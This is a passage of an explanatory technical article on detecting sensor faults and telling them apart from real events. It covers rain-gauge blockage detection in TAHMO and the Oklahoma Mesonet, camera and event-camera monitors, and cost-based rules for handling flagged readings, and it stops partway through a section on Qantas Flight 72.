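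The Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory (TAHMO), a network of more than 700 weather stations, has used the mixture model since 2019. The model needs about a year of past data from each station and its neighbours, and it cannot check a gauge on a day when any of those neighbours fails to report. Because of these missing reports, more than half of the station models cannot run on a typical day.

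The test data came from 81 stations of the Oklahoma Mesonet and 23 TAHMO stations in Kenya. Tematelewo trained the methods on Oklahoma data from 2008 and Kenyan data from 2020, and tested them on data from the following year. To simulate a blockage, the study replaced every reading from a chosen day to the end of the year with zero. In the first tests, 5 to 20% of the gauges failed at random places and times, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

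The study defines the false alarm rate as the share of alarms that are false, and counts only the first alarm from each station. An alarm from a gauge before its blockage begins also counts as false. Suppose 12 of 81 gauges are blocked, and the monitor flags all 12 plus 3 working ones. The false alarm rate is then 3/15, or 20%. If it were defined as the share of working gauges flagged, it would be 3/69, or about 4%. The study's definition suits a network manager, who wants to know what share of technicians' trips will be wasted.

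The target was to miss at most 5% of blockages while keeping false alarms to at most 20% of all alarms. The table gives the shortest average delays, in days, among settings that met both limits, or "none" if no setting did. For comparison, TAHMO's manual check against satellite data has a delay of about 90 days.

| Method | Oklahoma, 5% blocked | Oklahoma, 20% blocked | Kenya, 5% blocked | Kenya, 10% blocked | Kenya, 20% blocked |
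|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter | 50 | 55 | 130 | 160 | none |
| Kernel regression | 16 | 15 | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Joint Gaussian | 16 | 12 | 75 | 112 | 62 |
| Mixture model | 10 | 12 | 20 | 50 | 30 |

Tematelewo suggests that detection took longer in Kenya because rain there is less frequent and more local, and there are fewer stations. The Kenyan delays don't rise steadily with the share of blocked gauges, probably because 5% of 23 stations is only about one gauge, so chance has a large effect.

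The delays also depend heavily on how the study chose the settings. With 15% of the Oklahoma gauges blocked, the best settings gave 12 days for the mixture model and 10 for the joint Gaussian. Another comparison, which held missed alarms at 5%, gave 23 and 66 days. The dissertation also plots false alarms against delay, which shows more of the possible trade-offs.

The deployed mixture model raises an alarm after one day of evidence, and usually more than 20% of those alarms were false. When 5% of the Kenyan gauges were blocked, waiting for four days of evidence reduced the share of false alarms to about 15%. The model still detected every blockage, with a delay of 25 to 30 days.

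### Clusters of blocked gauges

A dust storm can block several neighbouring rain gauges on the same day. They then all read zero, so a gauge in the middle of the group appears to be correctly recording a dry day. The median filter fails completely once more than half of a gauge's neighbours are blocked, because the median of their readings is then zero.

To test the methods on common-cause failures, Tematelewo blocked groups of neighbouring gauges at once, up to eight in Oklahoma and five in Kenya. Some methods still did fairly well when working stations surrounded the group. In Oklahoma, the mixture model detected blocked groups of two to five gauges in 37 to 50 days on average. It failed for groups of six or more because all five stations it uses for comparison can then be blocked too. Kernel regression and the joint Gaussian, which use the whole network, kept working.

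Groups of blocked gauges at the edge of the network were harder to detect because they have no working stations on one side for comparison. In Kenya, the mixture model needed 66 days to detect an edge group of two and the joint Gaussian needed 108, while the other two methods could not meet the limits. None of the four methods could meet them for three or more blocked gauges at the edge. Tematelewo suggests using stations in Tanzania and Uganda to check gauges near those borders, which would in effect move the edge of the network outwards.

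### Diagnosing all the gauges together

The four methods check each gauge separately and assume that all its neighbours are working, even if some are blocked. The dissertation's third chapter, written with Thomas Dietterich, instead uses consistency-based diagnosis, which searches for a set of faulty sensors that explains the readings of the whole network. It needs only a model of working sensors, so it can in principle find kinds of fault that nobody has described.

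The first of its three methods, PCSD-SAT, tests whether each gauge is consistent with its neighbours under every combination of working and broken gauges. It then searches for the smallest set of broken gauges that makes the network consistent. In an example with five gauges, A and B always report zero while the other three report rain on most days. No single broken gauge would explain all the conflicts, but either A and B or A and D would. Since D reported rain and a blocked gauge reports zero, the diagnosis is that A and B are blocked.

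The other two methods replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of trust in each sensor. PCSD-JIKR uses kernel regression and PCSD-JIGM uses the joint Gaussian, and both follow the same steps:

1. Give every sensor a trust value of 1.
2. Predict each sensor's reading from the others, giving less weight to those with low trust.
3. Compute how probable a reading at least as extreme as the actual one would be, given the prediction.
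4. If this probability is below a set level, reduce the sensor's trust a little.
5. Repeat until the trust values stop changing, and report the sensors whose trust is below a threshold.

In a group of blocked gauges, the outer ones lose trust first because their readings conflict with those of working gauges nearby. Predictions for the inner gauges then depend less on the outer ones and more on working gauges farther away, so the zeros from the inner gauges begin to look wrong too.

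Anyone implementing these methods should check how far trust can fall, because the text and the printed algorithm differ. In the text, trust shrinks towards the probability from step 3, which can be close to zero, but in the algorithm, with the settings used in the experiments, it cannot fall below 0.6. A blocked gauge would therefore keep at least 60% of its weight in the kernel version.

The next table compares average delays, in days, at a missed alarm rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of at most 20%. In the first column of results, 15% of the gauges are blocked at random. In the other columns, one group of gauges is blocked on the same day.

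| Method | Oklahoma, random | Oklahoma, 8 inside | Oklahoma, 8 at edge | Kenya, 3 inside | Kenya, 3 at edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | 23 | none | none | 63 | none |
| Kernel regression | 63 | 74 | 52 | 65 | none |
| Joint Gaussian | 66 | 54 | 67 | 93 | none |
| PCSD-JIKR | 36 | 35 | none | 62 | none |
| PCSD-JIGM | 44 | 42 | 30 | 75 | 74 |

PCSD-JIGM was the only method to meet the limits in every column, and the only one to detect an edge group of three in Kenya, though it failed there for groups of four and five. PCSD-SAT met the limits for random blockages in Oklahoma, with a delay of 58 days, but met them for almost none of the groups. Tematelewo attributes this to PCSD-SAT's rigid yes-or-no flags.

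The mixture model detected random blockages fastest when up to 20% of alarms were allowed to be false. With a 5% limit, PCSD-JIKR was fastest in Oklahoma, at 36 days, and PCSD-JIGM was fastest in Kenya, at 48 days. The third chapter's formula for the false alarm rate divides by the number of working gauges, unlike the second chapter's. But both chapters give the same detection delays for the older methods on grouped blockages, so the calculation was probably the same in both.

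Tematelewo recommends raising an alarm whenever the mixture model raises one, or when PCSD-JIKR or PCSD-JIGM finds a group of faults. This would cover both random and grouped blockages, but it would also combine the methods' false alarms. The Kenyan stations were among those with the most complete data. Many TAHMO stations elsewhere are far apart, poorly maintained or offline for long periods, so the methods would probably perform worse there.

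Checking a reading against a different kind of instrument can avoid a weakness that sensors of the same kind share. The Oklahoma Mesonet compares its gauges with rainfall estimates from Doppler radar, which still works when dust blocks a gauge. Sub-Saharan Africa lacks weather radars, so the study looked for methods that use only the gauges. An independent instrument can also be faulty, as a reference station was when satellites recorded low ozone over Antarctica.

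### Events that break sensors

A dust storm that blocks rain gauges is a real event. Tematelewo also mentions violent thunderstorms, floods and hurricanes as causes of simultaneous faults. In such cases, a monitor should not be limited to either "fault" or "event", because both labels are correct. If a flood damages five water-level sensors, labelling their readings faulty is correct, but the operator still needs to know about the flood.

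Sensor failures can be evidence of a rare event. Suppose each of ten sensors fails independently on one day in 1,000. The chance that three or more fail on the same day is about 1.2 in 10 million, or about once in 23,000 years. Three failures in one day therefore almost certainly have a common cause. Their locations can help identify it. Failures along a river valley suggest a flood, while failures of sensors that share a power line but stand in different valleys suggest an electrical problem.

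The last readings before each failure can also help show its cause. A thermometer that climbs from 20 to 200 °C over several minutes and then stops reporting has probably recorded a fire that destroyed it. The monitor should therefore keep these readings when it marks the sensor as broken, and estimate separately whether each reading is reliable and whether an event has occurred.

### Events that reach only one sensor

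Some events are too small to affect a neighbouring sensor. A storm 5 km across can never cover two stations at once if they form a grid with 10 km between them, and on average it covers only 0.2 stations. With 2 km between stations, it covers about five. The distance between sensors sets a lower limit on the size of event that neighbours can confirm.

The odds should allow for events that affect only the flagged sensor. With three neighbours and no deviations, the earlier calculation gave odds of about 1,200 to 1 for a fault, assuming that each neighbour would deviate in 80% of events. If 10% of events affect only the flagged sensor, the odds fall to about 93 to 1. If half of all events are that local, the odds are about 20 to 1. If all of them are, the odds stay near the original 10 to 1, because the neighbours provide no information.

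Tematelewo tested the effect of distance by ignoring all stations within a certain radius of each gauge. With 15% of the Oklahoma gauges blocked, the mixture model's delay rose from 27 days with all stations to 74 days without those closer than 10 km. Kernel regression took 62 days with all stations and 103 days without those closer than 30 km. The joint Gaussian could no longer meet the limits without the stations within 15 km.

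Before rejecting a reading because nearby sensors differ from it, an engineer should compare the distance between the sensors with the size of the events that matter. A thermometer 10 km away is a useful check on a reading that suggests a regional heatwave. But it would read normal even if a fire had just started under the flagged sensor, so in that case its normal reading is almost no evidence of a fault.

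## Checking a flagged input from a single sensor

When no second sensor measures the same thing, a monitor can still check a flagged reading against physical limits, the readings before and after it, and signals about the sensor's condition. Suppose an ultrasonic gauge hangs from a bridge, 8 m above a riverbed, and measures the water level once a minute by timing an echo from the surface. The next gauge is 50 km away, too far to confirm or rule out a local flood. The table gives a simple rule for each check, with limits invented for this example.

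| Check | Rule | Fault it catches | Event it would wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The level is between 0 and 8 m | A broken cable returns −2 m | A flood deepens the riverbed by 30 cm, and the level later falls to −0.2 m |
| Rate | The level changes by at most 10 cm a minute | A floating branch adds 50 cm | A dam fails upstream |
| Stuck value | The level varies at least once a day | The gauge repeats its last reading | The river runs dry |
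| Spike | A jump lasts for more than one reading | An electrical pulse disturbs one reading | A landslide sends a single short wave downstream |
| Drift | The gap from the usual level for the season does not grow for six months | The sensor ages | A long drought |
| Health | The battery is above its minimum voltage | A dying battery distorts the readings | A flood arrives after days of storm cloud, when the solar panel has barely charged the battery |

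### Limits on value and rate

A limit on the sensor's value catches what Jombo and colleagues call a hard-over fault, in which the output jumps above its maximum. Even a limit based on physics can go out of date. Zero was the lowest possible level when technicians installed the gauge, but the flood deepened the riverbed and made levels below zero possible.

A rate limit has to allow for measurement noise. If each reading has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 2.8 cm. Even in still water, the difference exceeds 10 cm about once in 2,500 readings, or four times a week.

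The engineer also has to choose which earlier reading to compare each new one with. For example, if the dam fails, the level might rise by 1 m within a minute and stay there. If the monitor compares each reading with the last one it accepted, it will reject every reading from then on. If it compares each reading with the one just before, it will reject only the first reading at the new level, but it will also accept a constant 1 m error from a faulty sensor after a minute. As a compromise, the permitted change can grow with the time since the last accepted reading. If it grows by 10 cm a minute, the monitor will accept the new level after ten minutes, which may be too late for a flood warning.

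### The course of the signal over time

The spike rule delays a genuine alarm by a minute, and how well it works depends on the sampling rate. At one reading a minute, a wave that passes in 40 seconds affects at most one reading, just like an electrical pulse. At one reading a second, the wave appears as a rise and fall over about 40 readings, while a brief pulse still affects only one.

An engineer could exempt readings of 0 from the stuck-value rule so that it doesn't flag a dry river. The rule would then miss a gauge stuck at 0, the same problem that blocked rain gauges cause.

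Drift is the hardest of these faults to detect because the river's normal variation hides it. If the gauge drifts by 1 cm a month and the monthly average normally varies with a standard deviation of 20 cm, the error takes 20 months to reach one standard deviation. Because a slow real trend can look identical, comparing the gauge with a known state of the river helps more than collecting more data from the same gauge. If the gauge reads 12 cm when a technician can see that the river is dry, either the gauge has an offset or silt has raised the bed.

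Jombo and colleagues describe signal-processing methods that extend such rules. These methods compute statistics of a stretch of signal, such as its slope, peak and kurtosis (a measure of how prone it is to extreme values), and associate typical patterns with particular faults.

### The device's own health signals

Many devices also report their battery voltage, internal temperature, error codes or lost messages. These signals can reveal a fault even when the reading looks plausible. Suppose the battery is low during 30% of faults but only 1% of genuine events. A low battery then multiplies the odds of a fault over an event by 30. But if the sensor is solar-powered and storm clouds leave its battery low during 15% of floods, a low battery only doubles the odds of a fault over a flood. Engineers therefore need to know how these signals behave during the events they want to detect, and data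 from a year of ordinary weather may not show this.

A good health signal is weaker evidence than a bad one because many faults don't involve the electronics. A gauge with a branch lodged under it, for example, can have a full battery and no error codes. With the original figures, a normal voltage multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.7/0.99, or about 0.71, which hardly changes them.

### Cameras

A camera frame contains millions of values, so it gives much more to check than a single water level. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives examples of four categories of camera fault: a cracked lens (hardware), deposits on the protective window (environmental), uncorrected lens distortion (calibration) and a frame whose lower half never arrives (software). The first two usually stay in the same place in the image while the scene moves. A simple rule can therefore report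 a blockage when one region stays the same for a minute while the rest of the image changes. This catches mud on the lens, but it could also reject a correct view of a lorry that the car is following at a constant distance.

A robot can check for a sensor fault by moving. If it turns its camera and the unfamiliar patch stays in the same part of the image, the patch is probably on the lens. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) describes a navigation system that provides similar evidence. When the system flags an image, it finds the regions responsible, and the robot backs away or turns. If several attempts fail to clear the flag, the system calls for human help. Either a blacked-out camera or a dead end would keep the flag from clearing, so this result narrows down the cause but doesn't identify it.

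Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise the camera's condition. *VALISENS* (2025) describes one that works on raw images and has classes for adverse weather, blockage by dirt, ice or fogging, and permanent defects of the image sensor. Its dataset combines public driving data, recordings from reliability tests, and physically induced faults. Having separate classes for weather and dirt preserves the distinction between event and fault, which a single image-quality score would lose.

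NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* documents a monitor for camera streams that works from a learned baseline. In its learning mode, the monitor watches each camera for a set time and records a baseline of frame-quality measurements for it, without sending any reports. In its active mode, it scores every decoded frame against that camera's baseline. It reports the sensor as invalid on any of four grounds:

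- the frame deviates significantly from normal operating conditions, which makes it out-of-distribution;
- something blocks, fogs or covers the lens;
- the video connection fails and does not recover after a set number of retries;
- the stream loses more fragments of video than a threshold allows.

Once the stream recovers and the frame quality returns to the baseline range, the monitor reports the sensor as valid again.

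The last two grounds are clear evidence of a fault in the data path, but the first is not, because smoke from a real fire can also make a frame deviate from the baseline. The monitor would then report a working camera as invalid when its pictures mattered most. The software that receives the report can't distinguish smoke from a broken camera unless the report includes the reason.

The monitor also raises an expected false alarm at every start-up. It sends one invalid report for each camera stream before processing any frames, then a valid report once the first frames pass. NVIDIA notes that this doesn't indicate a fault, so a maintenance log that counted every invalid report would record one false fault per stream at each restart.

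### Sensor health from a spiking network

A monitor can also look for camera faults in the activity of the network that processes the images. *VMEM-φ* (Rana, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) does this for event cameras, which record each change in brightness at a pixel (an "event") instead of whole pictures. A spiking neural network processes the recordings. Each of its artificial neurons builds up an internal value, called its membrane potential, and fires when this value crosses a threshold.

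The monitor uses these potentials, which the network already computes. For each channel in four layers, it calculates their mean, variance and kurtosis over a 50-millisecond frame and measures how the potentials vary across the image. It computes three scores from these statistics and keeps the highest. The first score measures changes in directions that rarely vary in clean data, the second measures how unusual the deepest layer's statistics are, and the third measures unusual spatial patterns. Rana and colleagues fitted and calibrated the monitor only on clean driving data, so it had no examples of faults.

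They tested it on six simulated faults at five levels of severity, averaging the score over 64 frames, or 3.2 seconds. The table's ranking columns show how often a random faulty window scored higher than a random clean one, where 50% is chance. The detection columns show the share of windows with the most severe fault that raised an alarm, at two false alarm rates.

| Simulated fault | Ranking, mildest | Ranking, severest | Detected at 2.8% false alarms | Detected at 0.5% false alarms |
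|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixels report extra events | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rectangular areas go blank | 80.0% | 98.7% | 100% | 0.8% |
| The whole image has too many or too few events | 51.9% | 95.5% | 85.1% | 34.9% |
| Patches flood with extra events | 55.6% | 89.2% | 78.8% | 78.3% |
| Events shift in time | 69.2% | 88.6% | 55.1% | 38.9% |
| Brightening and darkening swap | 51.1% | 56.8% | 9.2% | 3.4% |

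The monitor could barely detect the last fault, the swap, at any severity. A swap changes neither the number of events nor their positions, and the monitor's averages discard most of the remaining difference. Missing swaps does little harm for this network, because the most severe ones reduced its object-detection accuracy by only about 4%, while flooded patches reduced it almost to zero. The weak results for most mild faults are more worrying, because the monitor is meant to catch gradual wear.

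The false alarm rates are also high for a camera in constant use. With one decision every 3.2 seconds, a 2.8% rate means about 32 false alarms an hour. The stricter threshold reduces this to about six, but the monitor then misses nearly all the blank areas.

Which faults the method misses also depends on the network. When Rana and colleagues refitted the method to a different spiking network, it ranked the most severe swaps correctly 93% of the time, but it ranked the extra events from fixed pixels correctly only 83% of the time. An engineer who replaces the network therefore has to retest the monitor on each fault.

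All the faults were artificial, and the test included no labelled rare events. Rana and colleagues mention that scene texture can change the event rate, as can a badly set sensor, so a camera that is working correctly may be flagged for producing too many events. However, the method needs little enough computing power to run on small devices. A reduced version took less than 20 milliseconds per frame on four microcontroller boards, excluding the time to collect the potentials, but its average ranking for the most severe faults fell from 88% to 83%.

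### A second stage that names the cause

The checks so far mostly show whether an input looks wrong. If engineers have labelled examples to train on, a second stage can sort the flagged inputs by cause. In *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers*, Das, Werth and Morris (2025) used LOF to flag unusual network traffic to an industrial controller. They then sorted the flagged traffic into six known kinds of attack using a random forest, in which many decision trees trained on labelled examples vote.

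The stages use different features, which makes sense because the features that show an input is unusual may not distinguish between its possible causes. In the tests, LOF missed no attacks, and the forest classified the kind of attack correctly about 97% of the time. But all six labels are attacks, so if a failing network card triggered the alarm, the forest would label that as an attack too.

For images, it can help to check the signal before the content. *Halt the Hallucination* (2026) proposes a detector that uses successive stages to separate degraded signals from unfamiliar objects. On images with simulated dead pixels and stripes, the detector's false positive rate was 3.3% at a true positive rate of 95%, compared with 25.6% and 40.1% for two existing methods. But dense fog also degrades images, so a frame that fails the signal check may still come from a working camera.

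### Sorting novelty in camera-trap images

Tematelewo's dissertation includes a more ambitious sorter, for motion-triggered wildlife cameras. Its benchmark, Novel Snapshot Serengeti, contains 163,560 images from a Tanzanian national park. The training images show ten known species, one species at a time, moving or standing in daylight. The test images add five kinds of novelty: new species, new activities such as eating, mixtures of known species, mixtures of known activities, and new imaging conditions (twilight, night, and artificially added fog and snow).

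The accompanying system detects a novelty, characterizes it and accommodates it, meaning that it adapts to it:

1. A neural network scores each animal in the image against the known species and activities. If no animal fits any known species well, the species is probably new. If each animal fits a different species well, the image probably shows a mixture.
2. A separate density estimate for the whole image, based on an early layer of the network, helps to detect unusual light or weather.
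3. A logistic regression turns these signals into probabilities for "no novelty" and the five kinds of novelty.
4. The system compares the novelty scores of the latest 40 images with those of the first 300 and raises an alarm if they differ significantly.
5. After an alarm, it requests human labels for the half of the images most likely to be novel, and later retrains the network on them.

Tematelewo ran eight trials, each with one kind of novelty or imaging condition, and a ninth with none. The alarm worked in seven of the eight but missed the mixtures of activities. It also went off in the trial without novelty, which led the system to retrain itself for a change that had not happened. The retraining lowered its F1 score for recognising known activities from 0.95 to 0.88. F1 combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1.

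Retraining helped most with mixtures of species. The F1 score for recognising which species were present rose from 0.46 to 0.60, and the average error in counting animals fell from 7.6 to 2.5. For new species, the F1 score rose only from 0.05 to 0.07, because the system completely failed to learn the rare ones.

Having examples of a condition in the training data didn't guarantee detection. The sorter was trained on data that included fog but not night, yet the system separated night images from normal ones perfectly and did barely better than chance on fog. These figures measure only detection, not whether the system identified the right kind of novelty.

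No camera in the benchmark was broken, so the trials don't show whether the system could separate faults from events. The same design could include a class for broken cameras if there were labelled examples of them.

### Vision-language models as sorters

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so in principle it could describe a cause that nobody had listed. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) reports that one model, LLaVA-1.5, was often right when asked to identify the type of corruption in driving images, especially for weather and motion. These questions were multiple-choice, so they didn't test whether the model could name an unlisted cause. On a driving question, the same model answered "Going ahead" whatever the corruption and whatever the image showed. A correct diagnosis from such a model is therefore not evidence that its other answers take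 the diagnosis into account.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) later tested a way to judge whether a car had acted appropriately in an unusual scene. A model predicted the action the scene required from the start of a video, and a monitor compared that prediction with the car's actual movement. On 235 generated clips, the monitor was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a model that judged the video in one step. It caught 77% of the inappropriate actions instead of 54%, but its false alarm rate was 12% instead of 7%. The test covered unusual scenes, so it gives no direct evidence about broken cameras, but it does show a way to judge an unusual input without treating unusualness itself as the problem.

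### Causes missing from the training data

A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to assign one of them to every flagged input. Suppose an engineer trains a random forest on three causes of high readings from the river gauge: branches, dying batteries and floods. A boat then moors under the bridge, and the gauge measures the distance to its deck. Each tree applies a series of tests to the new reading and returns the most common label among the training examples with the same results. Because the boat raises the reading for hours, as a flood does, nearly all the trees may vote for "flood". Their agreement only means that a flood fits the reading better than the other two causes do.

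Calibrating the sorter's probabilities doesn't solve this. Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, calibrated a classifier for a rocket engine's valves so that about 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 80% would belong to the named class. Because that holds only for cases like those in the calibration data, they added a separate out-of-distribution check, which can warn that a case may be unlike the classifier's training data. They have evaluated the system only on simulated data and say that it needs tests with real data.

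For the river gauge, the engineer could calculate a conformal p-value for each known cause by comparing the flagged input with labelled examples of that cause. If every p-value is 5% or less, the monitor returns "unknown". The method requires at least 19 labelled calibration examples of each cause. If new cases resemble the labelled ones, the monitor will return "unknown" for at most 5% of inputs with a known cause.

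Suppose 1,000 flagged inputs include 900 with known causes and 100 with new ones, and the sorter is right about 97% of the known causes. Without an "unknown" label, it makes 127 errors: 27 on known causes and all 100 on new ones. Now suppose an extra check labels 80 of the new causes and 45 of the known ones "unknown". The sorter then makes about 46 errors on the remaining inputs, and a person has to examine the 125 labeled "unknown". The reduction in errors is smaller if new causes produce readings much like those of known ones, as a boat may do with a flood.

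Inputs that people have examined can also be used to improve the system that sorts them. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026), which sorts unfamiliar images into several kinds, suggests retraining the classifier with newly identified classes. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) instead groups recorded failures automatically and gives the groups to a vision-language model as context. This raised the model's F1 score as a runtime monitor, which the paper attributes to the model better distinguishing rare but normal behaviour from unsafe situations.

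## Choosing what to do with a flagged input

After the checks estimate how likely a fault is, the system or its operator must decide what to do with the reading. Researchers have studied this decision much less than detection. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys monitors for learned systems that interpret sensor signals. In most of the work it covers, the alarm is a simple flag, and the researchers did not investigate what should follow it.

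### Five responses

| Response | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the reading | A fault is almost certain | A real event goes unnoticed |
| Substitute another source | A fault is likely and an independent source exists | The substitute is wrong or out of date |
| Keep the reading and act cautiously | An event is likely, or the cause is undecided and caution is cheap | Needless caution becomes so common that people override it |
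| Stop | Carrying on is dangerous whatever the cause | Stopping is dangerous too, as on a motorway |
| Ask a person | The cause is undecided and there is time | The answer comes too late |

Discarding a reading from one calculation should not rule out using it elsewhere. A temperature of 70 °C that is probably a fault can be left out of the monthly average and still prompt someone to check for a fire. Wrongly leaving it out of the average does little harm, but ignoring it altogether could mean missing a fire.

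A substitute can be a backup sensor's reading, the last good value or a repaired version of the input. Ferreira and colleagues list methods that remove haze or water drops from an image and fill in blocks of damaged pixels. The filled-in pixels are guesses, so if the damaged block covered a pedestrian, the repaired image might well show an empty road.

Substitution helps only when the sensor is the problem. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an overturned truck, which a vision system may fail to recognise even though it was trained on trucks. A backup camera would show the same truck. The image is correct and should be kept, but the model's interpretation of it is doubtful, so the system should rely on the model less. They suggest that a classifier could, for example, give a coarser answer, such as "vehicle" when it can't distinguish "car" from "truck".

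Another option is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the learned component. This is hard when the system depends on vision, because few simple controllers can work without vision. The usual fallbacks are therefore emergency braking, which can be unsafe on a motorway, and handing control to a human driver, which is hazardous when there is little time. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 150 metres if its driver needs five seconds to take over.

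### A rule based on costs

The choice between these responses depends on how much loss each mistake causes. Suppose ignoring a real event causes a loss of 100 units, acting on a fault causes a loss of 5, and correct decisions cause none. Let p be the probability that the flagged reading is a fault, so 1 − p is the probability that it is a real event. Ordinary readings that the monitor flags by chance count as faults here, because acting on them is also needless.

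Discarding the reading then costs 100(1 − p) on average, and acting on it costs 5p. Discarding is cheaper when

100(1 − p) < 5p, which means p > 100/105, or about 95%.

Whether to act on a flagged reading depends on how likely it is to be a fault and how much worse it is to miss a real event than to respond to a fault. If missing a real event is 20 times as bad, a reading that is 90% likely to be a fault is still worth acting on.

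Now suppose a person can check the reading at a cost of 2 and is always right. Asking the person costs less than acting when 2 < 5p, or p is above 40%. It costs less than discarding when 2 < 100(1 − p), or p is below 98%. The lowest-cost choice is therefore to act when p is below 40%, ask when it is between 40% and 98%, and discard when it is above 98%.

| Probability of a fault | Average cost of discarding | Average cost of acting | Cost of asking | Cheapest |
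|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 1 | 2 | Act |
| 60% | 40 | 3 | 2 | Ask |
| 90% | 10 | 4.5 | 2 | Ask |
| 97% | 3 | 4.85 | 2 | Ask |
| 99% | 1 | 4.95 | 2 | Discard |

A check that cost more than about 4.76 would never be the best choice. Errors and delays also shrink the range of p in which asking is worthwhile. If the person gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the range is 72% to 98%. Below 72%, the risk that the person dismisses a real event outweighs the benefit of asking. If the person is always right but an event does 30 units of harm before the answer arrives, the range is only 91% to 97%. Below 91%, it is better to act at once and investigate afterwards.

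The same calculation applies to cautious actions, such as slowing a machine down. Suppose that slowing down causes a loss of 1 whether the input comes from a fault or a real event, and reduces the harm from an event from 100 to 10. If p is the probability of a fault, the average loss is 1 + 10(1 − p). This is lower than the loss from a perfect, instant human check when p is above 90%, and lower than the loss from discarding the input when p is below about 99%. Mild precautions can therefore be worth taking even when a fault is very likely.

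The rule depends on accurate estimates of p and of the loss from a missed event. If faults outnumber events by 99 to 1 and no further check helps tell them apart, p is 99% for every flagged reading, and the rule discards them all. That is the right decision if the loss from a missed event really is 100. If the loss is 10,000, the operator should ask a person unless p exceeds 99.98%, and few operators could estimate a probability that precisely. For rare and catastrophic events, it is probably safer to allow automatic discarding only for physically impossible readings.

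The operator should apply the rule to groups of related flags rather than to individual readings. Ignoring one reading from a long event does little harm, but ignoring all of them means missing the event, and a single human check can settle the whole episode. A sudden cluster of flags in one place also needs explaining.

### The Antarctic ozone readings

Such a cluster appeared in measurements that the Nimbus-7 satellite made over Antarctica in September and October 1983. The satellite measured the total ozone above each place in Dobson units (DU). One DU corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 mm thick at standard temperature and pressure. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) describes how a team at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center handled the data.

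The satellite's instruments recorded ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. Calculating ozone from this light is unstable without realistic starting assumptions, so the algorithm used 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 DU. It flagged data far outside this range, which it could not process reliably. Slow computers and a lack of digital data links had delayed processing by about nine months, so the team did not get to the October 1983 data until June 1984. The algorithm then rejected a large amount of the data from Antarctica.

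Bhartia and McPeters report that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. An instrument fault seemed likely because the satellite was well past its one-year design life, but the team soon ruled this out. Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), a RealClimate blog post, adds that the satellite's values for the rest of the world were normal. A failing instrument would probably have produced errors elsewhere too.

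The team then compared the satellite data with independent measurements from a ground station at the South Pole, which had measured ozone since 1961 and which NASA trusted for checking satellite data. The station's published values for the period were normal and about twice as high as the satellite's, but they were wrong. The station's scientists later retracted them, and according to Schmidt, someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument.

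This would also have made the cost rule give the wrong answer. Suppose the team had thought a fault and a real ozone loss equally likely, and had expected the station to report normal values in 99% of cases if the satellite was wrong but only 1% if the loss was real. The station's report would have raised the probability of a fault from 50% to 99%. Following the rule with the costs used above, the team would have discarded the readings. The error would have been in the 1%, which was far too low for an instrument that people operated by hand in Antarctica.

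The team kept the data and waited for another comparison. In October 1984 the station sent measurements directly to Goddard, and these matched the satellite data. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues from the British Antarctic Survey published the discovery, based on measurements from their station at Halley Bay.

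Those measurements could have resolved the question much earlier, but the British station did not send its data to the international archive that NASA used. Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's colleagues, had written to NASA's Wallops centre in October 1983 to report values around 200 DU and ask whether satellites could confirm them. Wallops did not manage the satellite instruments, and its staff forwarded the letter internally. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone contacted Goddard. Goddard had not yet processed that season's data anyway.

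### The popular version of the story

Many people have learned a simpler version. In their teaching slides *Anomaly detection*, Tan, Steinbach and Kumar (2004) write that a computer program treated the satellite's low values as outliers and discarded them. In *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a school text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, the scientists tell the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and so miss the low values that Farman found.

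The algorithm did reject the low values, but Bhartia and McPeters dispute the claim that nobody noticed until Farman's paper appeared. They are not neutral, because both worked for NASA, which funded their work, and Bhartia presented the team's results in Prague. However, the December 1984 abstract, which Schmidt reproduces, predates Farman's paper by five months. *Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument* (1986) also records the misleading station values, noting that the South Pole station reported unusually high ozone in 1983–84 while the satellite instrument measured very low values.

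Farman was more critical of NASA in an interview that a reader quotes below Schmidt's post. He recalled that NASA was flagging about 70% of one October's data and that no one was looking at it, though he acknowledged that NASA hadn't deleted it. Even the accounts sympathetic to NASA differ in detail. Schmidt, for example, puts the cut-off at 180 DU and the start of processing in August 1984. The evidence is fairly strong that the data survived and that the team knew of the low values before Farman published, but only the team's own account supports the claim that it noticed them within hours.

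### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, the opposite mistake injured more than a hundred people aboard Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth. Its computers acted on false data and twice pitched the aircraft nose-down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how the data passed a filter meant to stop them.

The false data concerned the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down when they detect a high value. Three separate units supplied the angle. While the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet, unit 1 began to send brief false values, or spikes, labelled as valid. The computers handled disagreements between the units as follows:

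1. They compared the three values 25 times a second. If one differed from the median by more than a set amount for over a second, they ignored that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
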